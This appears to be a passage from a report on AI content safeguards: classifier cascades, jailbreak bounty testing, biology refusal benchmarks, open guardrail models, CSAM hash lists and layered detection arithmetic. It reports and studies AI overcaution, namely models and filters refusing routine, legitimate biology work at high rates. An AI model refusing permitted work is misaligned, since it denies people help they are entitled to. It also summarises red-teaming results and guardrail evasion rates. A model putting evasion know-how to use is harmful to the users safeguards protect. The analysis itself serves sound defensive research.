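Here a stands for the activations, w for the weights, b for a constant, and σ for a function that converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. Training finds values of w and b that separate harmful exchanges from harmless ones. The system averages the score over neighbouring tokens so that a single odd word does not trigger an alarm.

A probe needs very little extra computation because it uses activations the main model has already computed. For Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, Cunningham and colleagues calculate that a probe would need about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion, roughly 21,000 times as many.

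When the probe's score is high enough, the system also runs the stronger classifier and combines the two scores:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

The scores in this formula are the totals before conversion into probabilities, so a negative score points to harmless content. If the probe gives 1 and the classifier gives -2, the final score is -0.35, which leans towards harmless. Using both works better than using either alone because they tend to make different mistakes.

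The table compares the four designs. The cost column shows only the computation that the classifiers add, scaled so that the 2025 design equals 100. A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that gets answers to more than five of the eight test questions, each with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

| Design | Cost | Production traffic refused | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Per 1,000 attempts |
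|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 design, rebuilt for comparison | 100 | 0.073% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.0187 |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.0089 |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 0.036% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.0088 |
| Final version with probe | 3.5 | 0.050% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.0051 |

The saving in computation is large. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* estimates that the final version adds about 1% to the computation needed to run Claude Opus 4, one of the company's larger models in 2025.

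The improvement in refusals is less clear. Anthropic reports an 87% drop, comparing 0.38 percentage points in the 2025 study with 0.05% for the final design. But when Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt the 2025 design with stricter limits on refusals, it refused only 0.073% of traffic. The final design refused about a third less than that rebuilt version, but more than either of the two intermediate designs.

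Anthropic's summary also describes the 0.05% as refusals of harmless queries, but the paper counts all refused queries. Some of those may have been harmful, so the false positive rate could be lower. The figure comes from a month in which the classifiers ran in the background on real Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic.

Scientists can face a much higher refusal rate than the average across all users. Suppose the classifiers refuse 0.05% of all queries, and all those refusals fall among the 1% of queries that concern biology or chemistry. The classifiers would then refuse 5% of biology and chemistry queries, and almost nobody else would notice.

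### What the 1,736 hours of testing established

Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking the final version. They found one high-risk vulnerability, after 30 hours of work, and no attack that got the model to answer all eight questions in half the detail an unprotected model would give. This is good evidence that a universal jailbreak was hard to find for skilled people with a financial incentive.

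It is weaker evidence that the final version is harder to break than the earlier ones, because the counts are so small. If testers should expect to find μ vulnerabilities, the chance of finding at most one is:

e^(-μ) × (1 + μ)

At the cascade's rate, testers would find an average of 1.7 vulnerabilities in 198,000 attempts, and the chance of finding at most one would be about 48%. Even at the rate of the rebuilt 2025 design, that chance would be about 12%. This calculation treats attempts as independent, but they are not, because testers learn as they go. Cunningham and colleagues have some other evidence for the combined design, since a probe and a classifier together let fewer attacks through than either did alone on a set of about 7,000 recorded attack exchanges.

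A test can miss universal jailbreaks that exist. Nobody in the reward programme found one that made the cascade answer every question as fully as an unprotected model would. Experts outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks for the cascade, though they needed substantial effort and automated tools. The final version could have similar weaknesses that nobody had found by publication.

The tests also did not measure whether a leaked answer would help anyone make a weapon. The graders were language models that checked answers against a list of expected points, and Sharma and colleagues found that this method sometimes confused general knowledge with usable instructions. OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* describes a related difficulty, which is that most people who are good at attacking models cannot judge whether a biological answer is dangerous, while most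 biologists have little experience of attacking models. OpenAI therefore pairs them for its most sophisticated tests.

### Refusals of routine biology

Anthropic's traffic figures cover all kinds of users. Wintermute and colleagues looked specifically at biology, using AI agents that could open files and run analyses. Fourteen specialists wrote two sets of tasks. The first had 61 routine tasks from published research, such as a request for small proteins that bind to a cobra toxin, which resembles work on antivenom. The second had 46 fictional requests that looked like ordinary research but had a hazard hidden in the attached data.

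The team tested models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI in 16 combinations of model and agent software. Refusal rates ranged from 7% to 74% on routine tasks and from 1% to 62% on tasks with a hidden hazard. Nearly every combination refused routine tasks more often than those with a hidden hazard.

In most combinations, the majority of refusals came from the company's filter, which blocked the request before the model could work on it. OpenAI's filter blocked 40% of routine tasks sent to GPT-5.5, and the model itself refused another 4%. Combinations that refused many routine tasks also refused many hazardous ones, with a correlation of 0.91. Wintermute and colleagues conclude that the filters were reacting to alarming words such as "pathogen" rather than to the biology. Such a filter has much the same weakness as a list of banned words, even if it is a trained classifier.

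The comparison is somewhat unfair to the filters because the routine tasks generally contained many alarming words, while the specialists had written the hazardous ones to avoid such words. The result therefore does not mean that filters block harmless biology more often than openly dangerous requests. Wintermute and colleagues also stress that the routine tasks are not perfectly safe, so a cautious company might reasonably refuse some of them.

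*RefusalBench* helps separate these effects. Weidener and colleagues at the company Applied Scientific Intelligence wrote 47 sets of three requests. Each set repeats the same task with a protein from humans, one from a serious pathogen, and one from an organism or toxin in the highest risk group. They put these requests to 19 models in May 2026. The table shows refusal rates for seven of the models, including on the 15 clearly harmful requests that the team kept private.

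| Model | Human protein | Highest risk group | Clearly harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 91.5% | 95.3% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.5 | 57.9% | 87.7% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 33.3% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 3.8% | 17.0% | 96.0% |
| Grok 4.20 | 3.0% | 81.7% | 100% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.0% | 1.3% | 1.3% |

Most of these models caught the obviously dangerous requests. The large differences are in the first column, where the requests were harmless and every refusal was a false alarm. Opus 4.7 refused more than twice as many of these as Opus 4.6, which had already refused everything in the other two columns. The extra caution therefore brought no benefit on this test, though it might have helped against requests the test did not include.

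Weidener and colleagues score each model by subtracting its refusal rate for human proteins from its refusal rate for the highest risk group. A model that refused at random would score zero. Grok 4.20 did best with 0.787, and Opus 4.7 scored 0.234. The score assumes that a model should refuse requests in the highest risk group, which is debatable because many of these requests had a legitimate research purpose. One example is designing a protein that binds to a bacterial toxin, which could be a step towards a treatment. By a more permissive standard, Gemini's 17% refusal rate might be better than Grok's 82%.

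Some models do recognise concealed purposes. In *ABC-Bench* (2026), a test of biological skills, the wording of one task hid its harmful aim, but Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 refused it every time. Models may therefore notice a hidden hazard more easily when it is in the request itself than when it becomes clear only after they analyse an attached file.

Researchers have also complained about the refusals, and interviews reported in NTI's *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* (2026) suggest that safeguards often restrict beneficial uses of AI agents in biology. One refusal can stop an agent's multi-step project, so even a modest refusal rate can be a serious obstacle. If each of ten steps has an independent 5% chance of refusal, the agent completes all ten only about 60% of the time.

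### A test of open classifiers

Outsiders cannot examine a commercial filter separately from the rest of the system, so LatchBio, one of the two companies behind *BioSecBench-Refusal*, tested six classifiers that anyone can download. LatchBio makes software for biologists, so it has a commercial interest in models that answer biology questions, as well as expertise in judging them.

LatchBio's *Open Source Classifiers Do Not Stop AI Bioweapon Generation* tested the classifiers on 33 hazardous and 40 routine tasks from the benchmark. Meta's Llama Guard 4 caught the most hazardous tasks, at 76%, but also flagged 55% of the routine ones. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard caught 24% of the hazardous tasks and flagged 28% of the routine ones, so it did no better than chance.

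Mistral's Shieldstral outputs a score, and the user sets the threshold. No threshold would have worked well, because routine tasks scored higher on average (0.072) than hazardous ones (0.005). Making the check stricter mostly blocked more legitimate research.

The categories the classifiers assigned were often wrong as well. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard classified a project to control malaria by altering mosquitoes as sexual content. Llama Guard 4 used its weapons category 34 times on routine tasks and only three times on hazardous ones. It caught most of the hazards under a category for misuse of computer code, probably because the tasks included scripts and data files. A classifier that catches a hazard because of its format would probably miss the same hazard in another format.

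gpt-oss-safeguard, which reads a written policy, showed a different problem. It usually mentioned the policy and the possibility of misuse, but in 84% of its runs on hazardous tasks it reasoned its way to the conclusion that the request was legitimate. Giving a model the right policy doesn't help much if it lacks the biological skill to apply it.

The title of LatchBio's post claims more than the test can support. The classifiers only labelled requests, and nobody measured whether an AI system would have completed them. The classifiers also had to read long genetic sequences as plain text, without tools to analyse them, and most were not built for this purpose. Llama Guard's measured rate was 76%, but with only 33 hazardous tasks, its true rate could plausibly lie between about 59% and 87%. LatchBio cautions that the results concern one layer and should not be applied to commercial developers'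 complete systems. Still, the test gives a company good reason not to rely on one of these classifiers alone for biology.

### Newer measurements

A better filter can stop more dangerous requests without blocking more legitimate ones. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on preventing pandemics, built a test called BioTIER from requests that a model should refuse and requests it should answer. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* reports that Google added a filter to Gemini 3.1 Pro while the researchers were finishing their work. Refusals of the risky requests rose by almost 30%, and the model answered the permitted ones as often as before. SecureBio concludes that the trade-off between answering dangerous requests and refusing legitimate ones is real but limited, and that a better definition of dangerous knowledge could probably reduce it.

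The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which used 542 BioTIER requests, notes that success on single questions does not establish that a model can resist an attacker who adapts over a longer conversation. BioTIER also doesn't show whether the answers are scientifically correct or useful.

xAI's Grok 4.6 had the best result on *BioSecBench-Refusal*. In LatchBio's tests, it was the only model to refuse more than half of the hazardous tasks and answer more than half of the routine ones. Nearly all its refusals came from its own reasoning about what the work would produce, rather than from filters. For example, it helped to neutralise toxins but declined to redesign them.

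This supports Wintermute and colleagues' argument that guardrails should analyse the biology rather than the wording. Their original evidence was thin. When they asked models to judge the tasks instead of carrying them out, GPT-5.5 and Grok correctly refused 14.5–19.6% of the hazardous ones, compared with 13% before. Grok 4.6 does considerably better, although "more than half" could still leave many hazards undetected. Relying on a model's own judgment also leaves no second safeguard if somebody finds a way around it.

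### Why developers accept false alarms

Anthropic says it chose its strict filters deliberately. When it released Claude Fable 5 in 2026, the company blocked almost all biology questions. Its tests indicated that the model could significantly help someone trying to develop a biological weapon, and waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the release by weeks or months. The refusal formula from the section on copyright implies that if a harmful answer is a million times as bad as a needless refusal, a model should refuse whenever the chance of harm exceeds about one in a million, a threshold that nearly every question about viruses would exceed.

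The argument is reasonable for questions that could contribute to a weapon. It is much weaker when somebody wants to understand a blood test, because refusing to answer them protects nobody. Anthropic reduced the harm from false alarms by sending blocked questions to a less capable model, Claude Opus 5, instead of leaving them unanswered.

On 7 August 2026, Anthropic announced a narrower filter. Staff had rewritten the constitution to describe harmless uses in more detail, consulted experts and retrained the classifier. In Anthropic's tests, the number of biology questions sent to the weaker model fell by about 85%. A large reduction was easier to achieve than it would be now, because the earlier filter blocked nearly everything. Anthropic wrote that the new classifier still generally catches harmful requests but gave no recall figure, so outsiders can't tell whether it misses more of them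 than before.

The update mainly helped patients, students and doctors. Requests about virology, toxicology and the design of molecules still went to Opus 5, because the same request could come from a drug developer or an attacker. For these requests, Anthropic now checks the user, much as DNA manufacturers check their customers. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* describes a programme, developed with the US government, that gives approved life scientists access to Claude Mythos 5.1, which is the same model as Fable 5.1 but with looser restrictions on biology. When Anthropic released the two models, the programme had enrolled its first participants, and access to Mythos 5.1 was limited to a set of US organisations.

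## Keeping lists and classifiers up to date and repairing them after evasion

To narrow its biology filter, Anthropic had to rewrite the rules, consult experts and retrain the classifier. Staff can add or remove one entry in a list without affecting the others, but they still have to find, verify and sometimes correct each one.

### From discovery to an entry

*Our Methodology and Data Standards* describes how the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) adds CSAM to its list. A team of 17 analysts searches the internet and responds to public reports. Fourteen assessors grade each image or video and record details such as the child's apparent age. The IWF's software creates the hash automatically once an assessor enters the grade. Five quality assurance staff check the grading, and they report to a different director from the rest of the team.

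According to the IWF's *All-time hash data*, its list had 3,224,085 hashes and 54 subscribing member organisations by the end of 2025. About a tenth of the hashes were added that year. Staff assessed 514,831 images and videos of child sexual abuse in 2025, and 38% of these were older items they were reviewing again to check the grading or add details.

Staff also assess files that are never added to the list. In 2025 the IWF assessed more than 600,000 images and videos from the British police's Child Abuse Image Database. A significant proportion did not qualify, either because they were not criminal under UK law or because assessors could not be certain that they showed a child.

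Neither of these IWF accounts gives the average time between finding an image and listing it, nor does NCMEC's 2025 report. The closest published figure is for removals. NCMEC sent companies more than 172,000 notices about specific content in 2025, and the average image or video came down after 2.6 days. The whole delay is longer, because that figure excludes the time before NCMEC has reviewed a file.

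### How many reviewers have to agree

Rottier, van Eeten and Zannettou (2026), in *Gold Standard or Gold-Plated?*, interviewed 14 experts about verification, most of them from child protection hotlines and police forces. They compared five organisations that manage hash databases. Two require three reviewers to agree on every item. Another varies the number with the difficulty of the case, and a fourth went from three reviewers to two after an internal evaluation found that the third reviewer added little. The fifth lets its members add hashes directly and dispute entries they think are wrong.

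To illustrate the effect of adding a reviewer, suppose each reviewer wrongly approves 2% of lawful images for the list and correctly approves 95% of illegal ones, and that their mistakes are independent.

| Reviewers who must agree | Lawful images wrongly listed | Illegal images listed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 95% |
| 2 | 0.04% | 90% |
| 3 | 0.0008% | 86% |

A third reviewer prevents nearly all the remaining wrong entries but keeps more illegal images off the list until somebody reviews them again. In practice the benefit is smaller than in the table, because an image that confuses one reviewer is likely to confuse the next.

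Rottier and colleagues also ran an experiment in which experts from the Dutch National Police classified 2,031 images and videos. When the experts could not see earlier votes, they agreed on 89.4% of files. Some of that agreement would have happened by chance, so the researchers also calculated Cohen's kappa:

kappa = (observed agreement - chance agreement) / (1 - chance agreement)

Kappa was 0.670, which implies that chance would have produced about 68% agreement. On a different set of files, with earlier votes visible, agreement rose to 97.1% and kappa to 0.893. Rottier and colleagues warn that the experts may have followed their colleagues' votes. If so, three visible votes are weaker evidence than three independent ones. Even with votes visible, at least one of the three reviewers disagreed on about 8% of files.

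The interviewed experts were evenly divided, with seven favouring two reviews and seven favouring three. One wanted "a smaller more accurate database over a larger, less reliable one", while another considered the third review a waste of reviewers' time. All mentioned the psychological strain of looking at this material. Several suggested using more reviewers only for difficult images. This seems the best use of limited staff, because a third review of an obvious case adds distress but very little accuracy.

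### Finding and removing wrong entries

In 2023 NCMEC hired Concentrix, a company that provides content moderators, to audit its whole list. Concentrix (2024) called this the first audit of any CSAM hash list. Nine moderators worked at an NCMEC site in Rochester, New York, from 16 October to 8 December. They reviewed each of the 538,922 distinct images and videos twice and questioned 59, about one in 9,000. Fifty did not meet the US legal definition, five were cartoons that also fell outside it, two were damaged videos, and two showed people whose age the moderators could not determine. NCMEC removed all 59 in less than five business days.

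This is good evidence that wrong entries were rare, but the moderators worked very fast. They made nearly 1.1 million reviews in eight weeks and spent 40–65% of their working time on them. Assuming eight-hour days, that is about four to six seconds per review, even though three-fifths of the items were videos. That may be enough to confirm a clear case, but an audit at that speed could easily miss borderline mistakes. The audit also covered only the entries NCMEC had at the time.

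After an entry is removed from the central list, every company that keeps its own copy still has to update it, and any report a company has already sent remains with the police unless somebody withdraws it. Concentrix did not say whether any of the 59 items had led to a report about a user.

List managers may also change what they are looking for. In October 2025 the IWF began using an "exploitative" category for images that fall short of the legal threshold but sexualise or victimise a child, or are linked to known abuse. Its staff re-examined some images they had earlier judged lawful, and in just over two months they placed more than 72,000 images in the category. The IWF has so far used the category only internally but intends to share it with companies. Companies would then need to keep it separate from the criminal list, because a match could justify removing an image but would not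 be grounds for accusing anyone of a crime.

### China's keyword libraries

China has published numerical targets for the upkeep of a list. The national standard *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), issued by the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China, took effect on 1 November 2025. It covers generative AI services offered to the public. Providers must use keywords, classifiers and other means to detect illegal or "unhealthy" input from users. An appendix sets out what an adequate keyword library contains:

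- at least 10,000 keywords in total
- at least 200 for each of eight risks grouped under violations of "socialist core values", which include inciting subversion of state power, promoting terrorism and spreading pornography
- at least 100 for each of nine kinds of discrimination
- updates at least once a week

The minimums for individual risks add up to 2,500 keywords, so a provider can distribute the other 7,500 as it chooses. The appendix is marked "for reference", so its numbers are guidance on assessment rather than part of the main requirements. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which published an English translation, considers it unclear how enforceable the stricter measures are.

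These targets are easy to inspect, but they measure effort rather than results. A library of 10,000 keywords could still miss most harmful requests, and a provider could meet the weekly target by adding one word. The same appendix partly addresses this with banks of test questions, which providers should update at least monthly. One bank has at least 500 questions that a model should refuse, and another has at least 500 that it should answer. The second includes questions about China's political system, history and ethnic groups, topics on which a keyword check is especially likely to flag harmless questions.

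### Retraining a classifier or editing its policy

When the rules change, developers have to retrain a conventional classifier, but with a model that takes the policy as input, such as gpt-oss-safeguard, they can edit the policy instead. OpenAI uses an internal model of this kind, Safety Reasoner, when it launches new products. The company often starts with strict policies and adjusts them as it learns more about the risks. Adjusting a policy takes less time than retraining a classifier.

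Developers can also share policies. In *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026), OpenAI published policies on protecting teenagers, written as prompts for gpt-oss-safeguard. A small company can start from these, much as it can start from somebody else's hash list. But the model must still apply the policy correctly to every post, whereas a hash list contains decisions already made.

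Giving a guardrail model a new policy does not always change its decisions. *SingGuard* (2026) explains that guardrails trained on fixed rules often learn to label content by its surface features, and may keep doing so after a developer puts a different policy in the prompt. SingGuard's developers try to prevent this by training the model on the same content under several policies. An example labelled unsafe under one policy becomes safe when they narrow the rule or add an exemption, so the model has to use the policy to label it correctly.

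In *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025), OpenAI gave its models several policies at once and counted an answer as correct only if it was right about all of them. The larger gpt-oss-safeguard model scored 46.3%, the smaller one 43.6%, and Safety Reasoner 52.2%. The general-purpose models that OpenAI trained further to make gpt-oss-safeguard scored only about 32%, so the extra training helped.

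These scores understate how accurately the models judge each policy. If there were five policies, for example, a model that judged each one correctly 86% of the time would get all five right only 47% of the time, assuming independent mistakes. OpenAI did not publish the number of policies, so readers can't work out the accuracy for each one.

Reading a policy also takes time. *LPG* (Li, Zhao and Xiao, 2026) trained a small model to replace most of its written reasoning with ten steps of internal computation. The model averaged 84.5% accuracy and ran about 11 times faster than a reasoning model of similar size. It still names the policy clauses that the content violates, but it gives a reviewer less reasoning to check.

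### When a list pays for itself

The legal scholar Louis Kaplow analysed a similar choice in *Rules versus Standards* (1992). A rule, such as a speed limit of 55 miles per hour, settles in advance what is forbidden. A standard, such as a ban on driving at an excessive speed, leaves much of that decision until somebody applies it. Rules take more work to write because lawmakers have to settle the answer beforehand, while standards take more work to apply because people have to work it out in each case. Kaplow concluded that rules make more sense when the same kind of case comes up often.

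An entry on a hash list is like a very narrow rule that covers one item. Let E be the cost of verifying and adding it, m the cost of matching a copy, j the cost of judging a copy without a list, and n the number of copies that appear. The list is cheaper when E + n × m is less than n × j, or:

n > E / (j - m)

Suppose, with invented prices, that an entry needs three human reviews at $1 each, so E is $3, and that each match costs $0.0001. If a model can judge a copy by itself for $0.0021, the list becomes cheaper after 1,500 copies. If a person has to confirm each judgment, j is about $1, and the list becomes cheaper after about three copies.

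For CSAM, the lower number is more relevant because a person should confirm a new judgment before a company reports somebody to the police. In 2025 companies sent NCMEC an average of 2.1 copies of each distinct image and 3.6 of each distinct video. Entries keep working for years, so many would save more than they cost at these prices. Most of the saving disappears if staff also look at every match, as Amazon's do for its photo service. In that case the list is useful mainly for accuracy, because a reviewer can compare a copy with a decision that specialists have already made.

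With chatbot questions, n is usually close to one, so an entry for one wording would almost never repay the work of adding it.

Kaplow's reasoning also helps in choosing between a trained classifier and a model that reads a policy. Much of the classifier's work happens once, during training, while a policy-reading model repeats that work for every item. Suppose retraining costs $20,000 per policy change, and reading a policy adds $0.001 per item. With monthly changes, retraining costs $240,000 a year, so the policy-reading model is cheaper for services that check fewer than 240 million items a year. A small forum checks far fewer than that, but a large social network could exceed it within days.

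These comparisons leave out the consequences of wrong decisions, such as reporting people by mistake. A company may reasonably pay more for a slower method if it makes fewer serious mistakes.

### What an update can break

An update can also make a guardrail worse at something it used to do well. Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *POLY-GUARD*, tested 19 guardrail models on more than 100,000 examples based on the published policies of companies, regulators and professional bodies. They scored the models with F1, a measure that combines precision and recall and is high only when both are high:

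F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

In a comparison of four versions of Meta's Llama Guard on 23 categories of risk from Instagram, the average F1 score rose from 29.4 out of 100 for the first version to 60.5 for the fourth. The score for misinformation rose the most, from 4.5 to 69.2. But the score for hate speech, a much more common concern, fell from 77.7 in the third version to 73.4 in the fourth.

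Kang and colleagues conclude that newer models cover more risks but may do worse on common ones. Their evidence comes from one series of models tested on one platform's rules, and the drop for hate speech is small. Their results for other subjects include much larger drops, as these F1 scores show.

| Subject | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3 (8B) | Version 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online communities | 38.4 | 60.9 | 63.3 | 65.9 |
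| Cybersecurity | 61.9 | 88.0 | 81.6 | 83.5 |
| Finance | 23.7 | 64.6 | 49.6 | 58.5 |
| Computer code | 28.3 | 51.0 | 13.8 | 39.0 |
| EU privacy law | 16.1 | 64.4 | 32.7 | 6.0 |

Llama Guard's second version caught 60% of violations of EU privacy law, but its fourth caught only 3%. Meta changed both the underlying language model and the training data, so it is unclear from the scores which change caused the losses. A change in categories may also have contributed. *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (2026) notes that Llama Guard began with six categories of Meta's own and later adopted an industry list of 13 hazards. A company that relied on the second version for privacy would have lost nearly all that protection by upgrading to the fourth, even though the model had become better at applying Instagram's rules. Such a company should therefore repeat its own tests before switching.

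The same paper, *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail*, from the 2026 CVPR computer vision conference, tries to make image guardrails adapt to a changed policy without retraining. Its researchers trained and tested a model under five policies with different categories, and also tested how well it followed unseen policies. For one set of tests, Google's Gemini wrote policies at five levels of strictness. In the paper's examples, a cartoon that insults a politician is acceptable at the most permissive level, while the strictest level penalises even minor infractions.

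The researchers favour reinforcement learning over supervised fine-tuning. Fine-tuning teaches a model to reproduce example answers that people or other models wrote, which they argue can damage what it already knows. Reinforcement learning rewards the model for its own correct answers, which should disturb its other abilities less.

*PolicyShiftGuard* reports a later test in which the resulting model, SafeGuard-VL-RL-7B, had an F1 score of 62.5 on one group of policies but only 39.5 on another group with different definitions. The second group tests adaptation to unfamiliar definitions, but its policies may also be harder. Either way, the scores are too low for a company to assume that the model will apply a newly written policy correctly.

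### Repairs after evasion

When someone alters a forbidden image to get it past a list, staff can verify the altered copy and add its hash. The repair takes effect as soon as companies receive the new entry, and it affects only images close enough to match. Each altered copy needs its own entry if the list uses exact hashes, but a perceptual hash also covers copies within the match threshold. Repeated repairs can make a list much longer without adding much new material, as has probably happened with GIFCT's database.

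A classifier can learn from a few hundred examples of successful evasion and then recognise others like them. This is useful because evasion can affect much of what a classifier normally catches. Kang and colleagues took harmful examples that five leading guardrails had all detected and altered them to avoid detection. WildGuard, from the Allen Institute for AI, then missed 19.8% of them, and the larger of IBM's two Granite Guardian models missed 92.8%. Adding the altered examples to a list one at a time would do little to fix such a broad weakness.

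Kang and colleagues also found that the guardrails resisted attacks better in the most serious categories, such as AI practices that EU law prohibits. They suggest that the line between harmful and harmless is clearer in those categories. If so, developers might fix some weaknesses by describing the less serious categories more precisely, as well as collecting more attacks.

The effects of retraining a classifier are harder to contain than those of adding a list entry, because retraining can change decisions about content unrelated to the attack. Suppose a retrained classifier catches 80% of a new kind of evasion but also flags an extra 0.05% of harmless posts. A service with 10 million harmless posts a day would then have 5,000 more false alarms a day. A small test could easily miss this increase. If the developer checked 1,000 harmless posts and found no new false alarms, the true increase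 could still plausibly be as high as 0.3%, or 30,000 posts a day.

A developer can return to the previous version if the update causes too many problems, but that brings back the original weakness. It is often safer to run the new version in the background first and compare its decisions with the old one's. Editing a written policy is faster than retraining and easier to reverse, but the new wording applies to every later decision, so it needs the same comparison.

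Developers can also repair the matching method, which may catch a whole class of evasion without a new entry for each case. The patches to DNA screening software after the Paraphrase Project did this for many AI-designed proteins. But Monrad, Schmitt and Alexanian (2026), who work at the biosecurity nonprofit Sentinel Bio, write in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* that many current screening protocols may need further patches because AI agents have become more capable. They say they would give screening a lower priority if technical changes made it much less reliable.

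### What secrecy protects and what it costs

Organisations that manage CSAM hash lists normally share them only with approved companies and investigators. If the lists were public, offenders could find out which files a check would catch. Secrecy also helps repairs to a list stay effective, because an offender who could see each new entry would also know which files were still missing.

DNA screening has a similar problem. Monrad and colleagues want more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers by 2030, and 90% to identify sequences of concern correctly in realistic tests. They also want to keep "strategic ambiguity", so that someone planning harm cannot easily tell which suppliers might let an order through. This is a good reason not to publish each supplier's test results, but withholding them also prevents honest customers and legislators from seeing which suppliers are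 careless. The planned federal list of compliant suppliers will reduce the ambiguity, since universities have to know where they may buy.

The Paraphrase Project made its main paper and supplement public but restricted access to some of its data. The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science, a nonprofit, reviews requests for that data and grants access in tiers according to the hazard. The project's public page lists a first technical report from October 2023, two years before the main paper.

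This arrangement gave screening companies time to repair their software and let other scientists learn about the problem. However, an outsider who doubts the reported detection rates cannot simply download the data and repeat the test. Having an independent body decide on access is better than leaving the choice to the original researchers, who might be reluctant to help a critic.

Auditors of CSAM lists depend even more on the organisations they examine. NCMEC selected Concentrix, provided the building and the software, and trained the moderators to use it, although it did not intervene during the audit. Concentrix published a short letter that gave totals but did not explain why the 50 lawful items had passed NCMEC's review. Rottier and colleagues had to conceal which organisation used which procedure, so a company choosing between lists cannot use their study to find the one with the strictest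 checks.

Because the lists are secret, a person who is wrongly flagged cannot see the entry that matched and cannot prove the error if the list was wrong. List managers could help without revealing any hashes by publishing how many entries they remove each year and why. They could also tell companies to check for past reports that relied on a removed entry. A company that still had its records could then withdraw a report or restore an account, even if the user never knew what to appeal.

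Written policies are easier to publish, because a description of forbidden content does not identify particular files. A user can read the rule and argue that it does not apply. However, OpenAI warns that the reasoning gpt-oss-safeguard gives for a decision can contain invented material, including language that does not reflect the policy it was asked to apply. A user who relies on that reasoning in an appeal could be arguing against a rule the company does not have.

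## Systems that combine lists with judgment

Large AI companies usually use lists and trained models together. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* names classifiers, reasoning models, hash matching and blocklists among the company's tools for finding violations, and says staff may review what these tools flag.

### An uploaded image

Suppose a user uploads a picture to ChatGPT and asks a question about it. OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse* (2025) describes several checks:

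- Hash matching compares the picture with known CSAM, using a library vetted by Thorn and images that OpenAI's child safety team has flagged.
- Thorn's classifier looks for possible CSAM that nobody has listed yet.
- OpenAI's own classifiers consider the context, including the user's prompt.
- Trained staff review possible abuse, but only after a classifier has flagged it.

If hash matching or Thorn's classifier detects possible CSAM, the system stops ChatGPT from complying with the request. OpenAI reports all the CSAM it identifies to NCMEC and bans the accounts involved. If there is evidence that a child is still being abused, staff investigate further and send NCMEC a supplementary report.

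On 16 November 2026, OpenAI released its own image classifier, which approved organisations can use for free. In a test on users' uploads, the company estimated that the new classifier would flag 48% fewer images than its existing tool while finding about as many abusive ones, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026). If both tools correctly flag the same number of images, the new one's precision is about 1.9 times as high (1/0.52). The comparison does not show how many abusive images both tools missed.

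OpenAI (2026) also published a model card for the classifier, with test results, known limitations and advice on using it as part of a wider child safety system. Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026), in *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*, call this rare in a field that has offered very little transparency.

### A request in words

When a user requests an image with a text prompt, there is no file to compare with a list. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0* describes two stages of judgment. Classifiers first check the request and block it if it breaks the rules. If it passes, a reasoning model checks any input images, and then the finished image before the user sees it.

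Hash matching would add little to that last check because the picture is new. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5* describes a later version of the system with broader monitoring and several sets of evaluations for the higher-risk categories involving minors.

### What the report counts leave out

OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* gives a total of 126,597 reports that the company sent to NCMEC from January to June 2026, covering 126,226 pieces of content. It does not show how many reports began with a hash match, a classifier's flag or a written request, how many users were involved, or how many reports NCMEC found to be correct.

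The count is also a poor measure of how much abuse occurs. It could rise because more people misuse ChatGPT, because more people use it overall, or because the checks improve. It could fall because a new classifier makes fewer mistakes. Amazon's retracted reports are an extreme example of how unreliable an unconfirmed total can be.

### The arithmetic of two checks

Suppose a system flags an item if either of two checks flags it. The first misses a share a of forbidden items, and the second misses a share b. If their misses are independent, then:

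share that both miss = a × b

False alarms nearly add up. If the checks wrongly flag shares f and g of permitted items, again independently, then:

share wrongly flagged = f + g - (f × g)

For example, suppose the first check misses 20% of forbidden items and the second misses 30%, with false positive rates of 0.1% and 0.2%. Together they miss 6%, so out of 10,000 forbidden items, 600 get through, compared with 2,000 using the first check alone or 3,000 using the second alone. They wrongly flag just under 0.3% of permitted items, or about 3,000 in a million.

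The system could instead flag an item only when both checks do. The false positive rate would then fall to 0.0002%, but the system would miss 44% of forbidden items because an item missed by either check would get through. Human review works the same way, since a reviewer can remove false alarms but cannot recover items that the earlier checks did not flag.

In 2025, OpenAI published test results for the image generator in GPT-4o. Its checks on prompts and finished images let through prohibited output in 4.5% of tests and blocked 5.9% of permitted requests. Letting the chat model refuse requests as well cut prohibited output by about a third, to 2.9%, but more than doubled refusals of permitted requests, to 14.4%. OpenAI built these tests from deliberate attacks, so ordinary users would see different rates.

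### Shared blind spots

The formula for misses is usually too optimistic, because an item that is difficult for one check is often difficult for the other. Suppose that 10% of the forbidden items in the example are of a new kind that neither check can recognise. To keep the overall miss rates at 20% and 30%, the checks must miss about 11% and 22% of the remaining items. The share that both miss is then:

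0.10 + 0.90 × 0.11 × 0.22 = 0.12

About 1,200 items out of 10,000 would get through, twice as many as if the two checks missed items independently. Testing each check separately would not reveal the problem, since both miss rates are unchanged. A developer has to run both checks on the same examples and count the items that both miss.

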